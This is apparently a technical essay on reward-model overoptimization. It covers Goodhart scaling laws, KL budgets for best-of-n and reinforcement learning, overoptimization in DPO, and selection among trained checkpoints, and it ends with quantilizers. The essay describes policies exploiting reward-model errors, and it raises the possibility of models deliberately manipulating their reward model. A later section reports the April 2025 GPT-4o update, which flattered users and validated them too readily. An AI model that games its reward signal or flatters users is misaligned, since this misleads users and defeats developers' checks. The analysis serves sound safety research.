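| KL as a multiple of the peak's KL | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
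| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

Stopping early gives up little of the gain in true reward. If the peak is at 4 nats, or 147 draws, then 19 draws use half as many nats and collect 91% of the gain. Since nobody knows exactly where the peak is for a new reward model, it makes sense to aim well below the best guess.

### What α and β are taken to mean

Gao and colleagues explain the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. *Regressional* Goodhart happens when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normal, the expected true lead is a fixed share of the proxy lead, as with the ten seeds. Gao and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds approximately when the true reward is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. Under this effect alone,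 gold reward always rises with the proxy score, so they associate the effect with α. The proxy score rises roughly linearly in d, and α is lower than that slope by the amount lost to noise.

The decline needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves the responses outside the range that the proxy learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and optimization eventually produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues also found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which would fit with larger proxies being more robust.

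This reading is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate either effect. A feature that correlates with quality without causing it would also lower α, and would look the same as noise. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect their models to deliberately manipulate the reward model, since the models weren't capable enough, and they warn that the laws may not hold for models that are.

For best-of-n, both coefficients change roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all proxies and let only β change. The divergence at which true reward peaks grows exponentially with α/β, so it is very sensitive to β. If β falls by a fifth, so that α/β rises from 2 to 2.5, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20.1 nats.

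More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing, and this threshold was not noticeably lower for larger proxies. Repeating the data made little difference. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

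### Why the two methods have different budgets

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise true reward by the same amount, and also more to lower it by the same amount. Best-of-n always draws from the starting model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the last update produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

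Hilton and Gao write in a note for OpenAI that, in settings such as summarization, researchers there could typically reach roughly 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true reward began to fall. If the law holds in those settings, a peak at 10 nats means that α/β is about 2.15 and true reward would return to its starting level at about 74 nats.

Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach that figure, and 10 nats of best-of-n is not the same amount of optimization as 10 nats of reinforcement learning. Hilton and Gao describe best-of-n as the brute-force approach, which gains more per nat at small divergences but takes too much computation at large ones. Even best-of-4, whose divergence is at most 0.64 nats, significantly improved *WebGPT*'s answers as judged by people.

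Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not increase how far the policy could diverge before true reward fell. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It mainly made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

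### Larger models and repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues optimized starting models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. It did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model may just imitate the human demonstrations better, and that reinforcement learning then adjusts it in the same way as a smaller one. They note that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

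They also used their law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives:

R(d) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

The k rounds add β·d·log k to the gold reward. A single round would gain β·d at the distance where its gold reward peaks, and four rounds would multiply the gain at that same distance by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. With k rounds, the peak would be k times as far out, which is k² times as many nats. The improvement comes entirely through β, so fresh comparisons wouldn't reduce the reward lost to noise.

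The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, since the reinforcement-learning law can't be right near d = 0.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model on the comparisons themselves. These methods raise the log density ratio, log [Q(x)/P(x)], of each preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. That log ratio, multiplied by a constant, acts as an implicit reward, so the language model is also its own reward model.

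Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such algorithms also overoptimize. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each combination of model size and method at seven strengths of KL penalty. They used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset as the true reward.

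As the KL divergence grew, performance rose and then fell for all three methods. Models with a loose penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Model size mattered more than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences under the same penalties and overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. One likely reason is that a larger model in this setup is also a larger reward model.

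The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The two laws agree closely near the peak but differ far beyond it. The quadratic in d predicts that the win rate returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL, while the reinforcement-learning law predicts 7.4 times. A good fit near the peak is therefore weak evidence of how far the win rate falls at higher KL.

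Rafailov and colleagues also explain how overoptimization can happen without a proxy to query. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest for a model that gives A and B half the probability each, but it is equally low for a model that always answers C, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so training has many such solutions and can drift towards responses that no comparison supports. Correcting for length bias, a well-known flaw in preference data, didn't remove the decline.

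### How the budget grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues address the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that any policy with a KL budget of K satisfies:

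true gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the ceiling σ√(2K) from the previous section, and the part with M comes from a short argument about what can be learned from the data.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The data contain no information about any other response, so the expected true reward of an uncompared response is just the average.
3. The best anyone can do is to find the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of those.
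4. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) in expectation.

The bound holds however the reward model is trained, because it limits what can be learned from the comparisons. It also holds when the labels are noisy.

To show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. Their policy then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and keeps the highest-ranked. This is best-of-n with n = e^K, so it stays within the budget by the log n bound. For large K and M, its gain is about σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this is lower than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2.

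The resulting advice is to let the budget grow like log M. If K = log(pM), then n can grow in proportion to M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many draws, which adds 2.3 nats to the budget. Under the more cautious attainable version, they would justify only about three times as many draws.

The theory predicts that true reward stops rising once K exceeds what the data support, but it doesn't predict a fall. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so increasing the proxy score can't lower true reward on average. The fall in real experiments must come from reward models that score unfamiliar responses higher than the data justify, an error the theory doesn't include.

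Their experiment is a larger version of Gao and colleagues'. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a divergence of about 8 nats, on 128 prompts that were not in the proxies' training data, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

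For ten versions of the 0.6-billion proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M, so the returns to extra data clearly diminish fast. The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where √log M rises by only 40% and log M roughly doubles. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. When about a third of the preference labels were reversed, the fits were looser, at roughly 95 to 96%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

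Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about budgets. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. Their fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. In the best-of-n law, the height equals α/2 times the square root of the KL at the peak. A height that grows like √log M would therefore put the peak at a KL that grows like log M if α stayed constant, but Gao and colleagues found that α changes with the amount of data.

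### Whether best-of-n is the best use of a flawed score

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n makes good use of an imperfect reward model. Audrey Huang and colleagues concluded that it doesn't. They measured a reward model's quality by its mean squared error and judged each method by average true reward. They recommended penalizing the χ² divergence, which is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. This penalty is much heavier than a KL penalty on responses that become far more likely.

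*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring win rates. The paper describes a reward model by its pairwise error ε, the chance that it and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary responses is better. It then bounds how far best-of-n's win rate can fall short of a better target model's. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most:

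n·ε·log(1/ε) + (what n draws can't reach)

The ε term grows with n because best-of-n makes any outcome, including the reward model's mistakes, at most n times as likely. The other term covers responses that the target model gives far more often than the base model does, and it shrinks as n grows. With the right n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee possible for any method of sampling and scoring.

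The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the mistakes all fall on responses that optimization favours. If ε is 1% and n is 64, then n·ε is 0.64, and the logarithm pushes the bound above 1, where it no longer constrains a win rate. The reward model in *WebGPT* almost certainly misjudged more than 1% of pairs, yet best-of-64 still improved the answers. The theorem explains why a best n exists, but it can't be used to find that n for a real reward model.

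The same paper proposes a change that removes the risk of drawing too many candidates. Instead of keeping the top scorer, the new method draws n candidates and picks one at random from the top 1/c of them, where c is fixed in advance. This caps the density ratio at c, however large n is. The bound on the shortfall becomes c·ε, plus the reward out of reach at a density ratio of c, plus 1/n, so extra draws can only improve it.

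With c = 64 and 6,400 candidates, the team would pick at random from the top 100. By the reward model's scores, the pick would beat a fresh draw 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for ordinary best-of-64. But it takes a hundred times as many draws and moves the distribution by about 4.16 nats instead of 3.17. The team also still has to choose c, which is as hard as choosing n. The paper therefore predicts that ordinary best-of-n will remain the usual method except where people want to add draws without retuning. It also constructs cases in which the χ² penalty gives much worse win rates than picking at random from the top candidates, however well the team tunes the penalty.

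Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the right degree of caution depends on the prompt. They compare two ways of weighting candidates by their proxy score r, where λ controls the strength. Soft best-of-n weights each candidate by e^(r/λ), and the χ² penalty gives weights proportional to r/λ. If two candidates score 1 and 0.5 and λ = 0.1, soft best-of-n gives the higher-scoring one about 148 times the weight of the other, while the linear weighting gives it twice the weight.

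Whether cautious or aggressive weights work better depends on how many responses score near the maximum. When high scores are rare, Hsu and colleagues find that cautious weights gain little from the search because they seldom pick the few outstanding responses. When many responses score near the maximum, they find that aggressive weights mostly select for errors in the reward model. They call this second case heavy-tailed, but their scores have a fixed maximum, so the term has a different meaning than it does for unbounded errors.

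Their method estimates the shape of the score distribution for each prompt and adjusts the weights to match, somewhere between the exponential and the linear rule. They report that it outperformed fixed rules on maths problems, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests, across a range of language models and reward models. Because it uses only the scores, it can detect crowding near the maximum but not whether the top-scoring responses are good.

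## Comparing a pick among models with those divergence budgets

Suppose a team trains twenty seeds, saves fifty checkpoints from each run and ships the checkpoint with the best test score. It has chosen among 1,000 candidates, so the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives a divergence of 5.9 nats. The best-of-n law from the reward-model experiments, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, predicts the resulting gain in true reward. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward peaks at 4 nats (about 150 draws) and returns to its starting level only at 16 nats (about 24 million draws). At 5.9 nats, d is 2.43 and the predicted gain is 0.95, compared with 1 at the peak. By this estimate, the team chose among too many checkpoints but still got about 95% of the maximum gain.

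The forecast depends heavily on the ratio α/β, which is 4 here. At a ratio of 3, the same pick would keep 61% of the peak gain, and at 2, true reward would end up about as far below its starting level as the peak was above it. The number of draws matters much less. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so a cautious team would use log n, or 6.9 nats, which lowers the share of the peak gain kept from 95% to 90%. If checkpoints of the same run have a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 candidates offer about as much choice as 100 independent draws, which gives 3.6 nats, almost exactly at the peak.

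The more serious problem is that Gao and colleagues fitted their law to picks among responses, so its divergence is measured in nats per response.

### One pick per response or one pick per model

When developers apply best-of-147 to a language model's responses, they draw 147 new responses to each prompt and keep the best. The distribution of each answer can diverge from the starting model's by up to 4 nats. The picks are independent, so their divergences add up to as much as 4,000 nats over a thousand answers.

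A team that picks a model picks once. Treat the shipped model and everything it ever writes as a single outcome, and compare it with the same outcome under a blind pick. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into two parts:

D(model and its responses) = D(model) + D(responses, given the model)

The first part is at most log n. The second is zero, because a given model answers the same way whether the team chose it by score or at random. Users see only the responses, and by the data processing inequality, leaving the model's identity out of the comparison can't increase the divergence. The divergence of everything the chosen model writes from what a randomly picked candidate would have written is therefore at most log n nats. With 1,000 candidates the limit is 6.9 nats, however many questions the model answers. Users may react to earlier answers, as long as their reactions depend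 only on what the model wrote. The argument also assumes that nobody trains the model further after the pick.

Spread over a million answers, 6.9 nats averages about seven millionths of a nat per answer, but a single answer may still differ greatly from a blind pick's. Suppose each of the 1,000 candidates signs its answers with its own number, and the test always favours candidate 417. A blind pick signs "417" one time in a thousand, while the shipped model always does. Any one of the shipped model's answers, taken alone, is 6.9 nats from the blind pick's. Later answers add nothing to the total, because the first already reveals which model is answering.

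Models from one recipe are rarely so easy to tell apart. For example, a typical candidate might open 10% of its answers with a compliment, and the picked model 11%. Measured only by whether that habit appears, the divergence is about 0.0005 nats per answer. By comparison, a divergence of 4 nats per response means the chosen answers are about 55 times as likely as they were before, by geometric mean.

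### The spread between candidate models

If a model opens 10% of its responses with a compliment, picking one of ten responses can raise that rate to 65%. Picking one of ten models can raise it only if some of them do this more often than others. If all ten do it 10% of the time, the chosen model will too, whatever the team's test rewards.

The same holds for average quality. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' law is measured in standard deviations of individual responses. Responses to one prompt can vary a lot, but a model's average over thousands of prompts varies much less from seed to seed. Suppose the average true reward of the team's candidates is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on that scale. The ceiling σ√(2K) for 1,000 independent candidates is then 0.05 × 3.44, or 0.17, compared with 3.44 for picking the best of 1,000 responses to each prompt. The forecast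 of 0.95 for the team's pick was therefore at least five times too high, because it assumed the wrong spread.

The ceiling also limits losses, so even a test that ranked the candidates exactly backwards could lower average true reward by no more than 0.17. This limit does not hold if one candidate is far worse than expected under a normal distribution.

The cause of the decline may differ too. In the reward-model experiments, much of it probably came from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Picking one seed out of twenty doesn't usually produce strange responses, since each candidate answers normally and the test averages over many answers. But if the candidates are late checkpoints from reinforcement learning against a reward model, their answers may already be strange. If the team scores them with the same reward model, the pick will favour the checkpoints that have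 exploited its errors most.

### How much reward a nat can buy

The effect of a nat of KL divergence also varies between optimization methods, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare them. They note that a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour.

Researchers at Apple have worked out what an ideal method would achieve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is the average reward minus λ times the divergence. The distribution that maximizes it is known. It multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(r/λ)/Z, where r is the response's reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

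log [Q(x)/P(x)] = r(x)/λ − log Z

Averaging this equation under Q gives the divergence D(Q‖P) on the left. Averaging it under P gives −D(P‖Q). Subtracting one average from the other removes log Z and leaves the gain:

E_Q[r] − E_P[r] = λ · [D(Q‖P) + D(P‖Q)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which counts the movement in both directions. The result holds for any distribution of rewards.

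Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their theorem disproves the earlier belief that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. That claim goes too far. The theorem does refute the idea that the square root is the exact limit for every distribution, but the square root is exact for normal rewards. In that case the optimal Q is the original distribution shifted upwards by σ²/λ, and the divergence K is σ²/(2λ²) in each direction, so the gain is σ²/λ = σ√(2K). The theorem's formula gives the same answer and looks different only because λ stands in front of the bracket, and λ has to shrink as K grows. For small K, the square root is a good approximation for almost any reward whose tails are not too heavy, because the gain from a slight reweighting depends on the reward distribution only through its variance.

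The shape of the distribution starts to matter at the divergence of a best-of-ten pick, 1.40 nats.

| Rewards under the base | σ√(2K) | Largest possible gain at 1.40 nats | Gain from best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.67σ | 1.42σ | 1.42σ |
| Normal | 1.67σ | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| Exponential | 1.67σ | 2.71σ | 1.93σ |

Best-of-n reaches almost 100% of the limit for uniform rewards, 92% for normal rewards and only 71% for exponential rewards. It gains less from rare, outstanding candidates because it uses only the rank of each outcome, while the optimal policy weights outcomes by how much better they are. This is consistent with *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), which describes best-of-n as asymptotically close to optimal when rewards are bounded and some regularity assumptions hold.

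Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared real methods with the limit. They optimized Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for summaries of Reddit posts. They ran best-of-n with up to 10,000 draws per prompt and estimated its divergence using the method of Beirami and colleagues. For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, and the newer GRPO, each with many settings.

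| Method | Highest gain, safety (up to 9.1 nats) | Highest gain, summaries (up to 8.0 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.08 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit at every divergence, and both reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short. Even the 0.214 overstates PPO's gain, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues excluded its two best summarization runs as too noisy, and the best remaining run gained 0.187.

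These gains are in the reward model's own score, so they don't show when true reward falls, but they fit Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in true reward. The budget of about 10 nats that OpenAI's researchers reported for reinforcement learning would therefore be too large even for choosing among responses.

A noisy test makes picking among models even less efficient. In the ten-seed example, only about 0.3 of the 1.40 nats went into raising the long-run score.

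### Evidence from picks among whole models

Nobody seems to have published a law like Gao and colleagues' that relates true reward to divergence for picks among whole trained models. The closest evidence comes from research on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a team chooses before training.

The largest relevant study, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), reanalyzes seven collections of tuning experiments. A search replaces its current leader whenever a new configuration gets a better validation score. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when the current leader does worse on test data than an earlier leader did. They measure the loss relative to the largest improvement any leader had made over the first configuration, so a value of 1 means the search has lost everything it gained.

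They left out the roughly 38% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result. Among the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10%, the final pick was worse on the test data than the first configuration tried. The collections differed widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed overtuning and over 15% ended up worse than they began.

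Those figures don't show that the average curve has a peak. If a score is just true quality plus independent normal noise, the average true quality of the pick rises with every extra candidate, but some searches will still replace a better model with a worse one that got a higher score by chance. Finding a peak would require averaging the test results over many searches at each n.

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) did average in that way. For each m, the experiment drew 100,000 samples of m models from a pool of trained models, selected the model with the best validation score in each sample, and averaged the selected models' test scores. This average rose with m as long as validation and test scores were suitably correlated, as they were across different hyperparameter settings. When the correlation is weak, selecting by validation score is almost the same as selecting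 at random with respect to test score.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) is similarly reassuring. It compares tuning on a validation set with tuning directly on the test set, across 36,000 model variants from several families. The two methods often chose the same configuration, and the extra accuracy from tuning on the test set was small compared with the effect of splitting the data differently. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed.

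A decline does appear in a study of computer programs written by a language model. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, asked the model for programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, then scored them on a small synthetic test with 15 items and on a larger benchmark built from real genomic data. In one group of 114 independent attempts, the synthetic score tracked the benchmark score for most attempts but stopped doing so near the top, at about 0.87. The attempt with the highest synthetic score was a pathological program that did badly on the benchmark. When Smith simulated picks from larger samples of this group, the winner's average benchmark score fell, because larger samples were more likely to include that program.

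A second group of attempts, from a different prompt, contained no such program, and the winner's benchmark score rose and then levelled off. The difference comes entirely from the extreme end of one group. A sample of 15 from a group of 114 programs would include any particular one only about one time in eight, so a small trial would usually miss the bad program. A single bad case is also weak evidence of how often that prompt produces such programs.

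The damage was greater when a language model kept revising a program in response to its score. In one of Smith's runs, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the program became better adapted to the synthetic test. Each round builds on the last, so such a loop can move much further than a single pick from the same number of programs. Some final programs from other search systems had nearly perfect synthetic scores but reached only 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark, or found no patterns at all in real data. The best benchmark score in the study, 0.882, came from a run whose synthetic score never rose above 0.836.

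### Fitting a law to ten trained models

A team can try to measure the curve for its own recipe. Schneider and colleagues describe a 1997 method by Ng that estimates the error of the best of n models for various n, to find how many models one can consider before the pick starts to overfit. On noisy synthetic data, the method did better than choosing the top scorer, but it could be too cautious when there was less noise.

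With ten models from one recipe, the procedure is:

1. Score all ten on the test the team uses for picking. Then measure the true reward of each separately, for instance with human ratings or a long fresh test that played no part in the choice.
2. Sort the models by score and use the rank-weighting estimator to find the expected true reward of best-of-n for every n from 1 to 10.
3. Convert each n to d, the square root of log n − (n−1)/n.
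4. Subtract the models' average true reward, which is the result for n = 1, and fit the gains to αd − βd² by least squares.
5. Draw ten models from the ten with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this many times to see how far α and β move. Ordinary regression error bars would be much too narrow, because all nine fitted points come from the same ten models.

The last step matters most. Suppose ten models, ordered from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, have true rewards of 70.1, 71.0, 70.4, 71.6, 70.9, 71.8, 71.2, 72.3, 72.0 and 71.5, in percentage points on a long fresh test. The average is 71.28. Now suppose the top scorer and the third-best scorer swapped their true rewards of 71.5 and 72.3.

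| n | Divergence, nats | Gain in true reward, points | Gain after the exchange, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.22 | 1.02 |

For the original data, the fit gives α = 1.25 and β = 0.87. True reward would peak at about 0.5 nats, which corresponds to picking from three or four models, and picking from more than about 21 would be worse than choosing at random. After the exchange, β is slightly negative and there is no peak. Exchanging two models that are 0.8 points apart therefore changes the advice from training four seeds to training as many as the team can.

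The team also can't use ten models to estimate the gain from picking among more than ten. If the illustrative law held for this recipe, best-of-ten would already get 83% of the peak gain, and the peak would come at about 150 draws, far outside the data. To see the gain decline after the peak, the team would need several times 150 models, because the estimator becomes unreliable as n approaches the size of the pool.

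Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer another way to use the same data. Their theorem can be rewritten as a covariance under the base distribution, so the gain in true reward from optimizing a proxy can be forecast from base samples alone:

true gain = Cov_P(true reward, e^(r/λ)/Z)

Here r is the proxy score. For ten models, this means weighting each one by e^(r/λ), dividing by the total weight and comparing the weighted average of true reward with the plain average. The weights change smoothly as λ falls, so the top scorer comes to dominate the average less abruptly. The method can't make up for too few samples, though. In their tests on language models, 10 or 100 samples per prompt systematically underestimated the achievable gain at high divergence, and a stable curve took about a thousand.

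With only ten models, it is hard to tell even whether the score and true reward rise together. If their sample correlation is 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.89. With a hundred models, it would run from 0.46 to 0.71. A team with records from past sweeps could therefore get a better estimate by pooling them, after standardizing the scores and true rewards within each sweep. This assumes that the test has the same weaknesses in every sweep.

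### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The published laws assume that α is positive, meaning that selecting on the proxy helps for at least the first few draws. That assumption probably failed for the selection process OpenAI used before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

The update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose it. Engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The company kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred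 the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms the main points. Offline tests looked good and the A/B test was positive, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

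Neither account gives the number of candidates. If there were 50 versions and five finalists, the whole selection would account for at most 3.9 nats of divergence, and the A/B test alone for at most 1.6. On a naive reading of the published budgets, such a pick would have been safe.

The budgets miss this failure for two reasons. First, training had already shifted the candidates, and the log n bound doesn't count changes that training made to all of them. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI returned to was also among the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The tendency had therefore been building up since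 before the final pick, and it isn't public how much the finalists differed in it.

Second, the A/B test shared a bias with the training. Thumbs ratings were among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. People tend to like being flattered, so all of these measures could favour a flattering model. If the finalists differed mainly in how much they flattered, the version users liked best may have been the worst for them. If score and true reward are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, the highest-scoring of five finalists would on average have a true reward 0.58 standard deviations below that of a random finalist, at a divergence of only 0.81 nats. In the best-of-n law, α is then negative, and true reward falls from the first extra draw.

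More tests of the same kind would not have helped much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging k reward models brings the result of optimization closer to the ideal at a rate of 1/√k, but their proof assumes the models are right on average. Measures that all reward flattery can agree closely with one another and still be wrong. The testers' impressions were valuable because they did not depend on whether users had enjoyed the conversation. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

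## Rare failures and alignment tests under selection

A team that picks the best of ten models may worry more about a rare fault than about average quality. Suppose one model in 10,000 from its recipe has a hidden tendency to leak customers' data. Testing ten models could not measure that rate, but the cap of n on the density ratio still limits how much selection can raise it. An outcome with base probability p has probability at most np after selection, so the best of ten has the fault with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

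The same limit applies to expected loss. Let L(x) be the harm that outcome x causes, with no outcome counting as less than zero. Since Q(x) is at most n·P(x) for every x:

E_Q[L] = Σ Q(x)·L(x) ≤ n · Σ P(x)·L(x) = n · E_P[L]

Expected loss can grow in proportion to n, while the expected gain in quality grows only about as fast as √(2 log n), so at some n the worst-case expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose the data leak would cost $50 million, which makes the expected loss from a blind pick $5,000. Suppose also that each standard deviation of quality is worth $100,000, that quality is normally distributed, and that the test measures it without noise.

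| n | Gain from quality | Largest possible rise in expected loss | Net, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $116,000 | $20,000 | $96,000 |
| 10 | $154,000 | $45,000 | $109,000 |
| 20 | $187,000 | $95,000 | $92,000 |
| 50 | $225,000 | $245,000 | −$20,000 |
| 100 | $251,000 | $495,000 | −$244,000 |

The worst case happens only if faulty models always get the top scores. If the fault is independent of the score, the chance that the selected model has it stays at one in 10,000 for every n.

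The bound also covers harm that every model does occasionally. Suppose ten candidates average one dangerous answer in ten million. Over 100 million questions, a model picked at random would average ten dangerous answers, and the one selected as best would average at most a hundred.

To use the bound, the team needs a rough estimate of p. If it has audited 300 past models from the same recipe without finding the fault, it can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. Best-of-ten could then ship a model with the fault up to 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 30,000 audits without finding the fault, so for whole models, a claim that p is very small usually rests on judgment rather than counting.

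### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a cap on the density ratio to design safer AI agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times as large.

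The essay *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no strategy can have a better guarantee for a given density ratio. Suppose an adversary can choose which outcomes carry the hidden loss, as long as the blind pick's average loss stays at k. The adversary would put all the loss on the outcome whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor relative to the base. The expected loss is then k times the largest density ratio, so a cap on the ratio matters more here than any average of it.

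Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest possible average score for a given cap. Best-of-ten and a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth both have a cap of 10. With normal scores, the quantilizer averages 1.75σ above the mean and best-of-ten averages 1.54σ, because best-of-ten lands outside the top tenth 35% of the time. But using the quantilizer requires knowing where the top tenth begins, which takes many more than ten draws.

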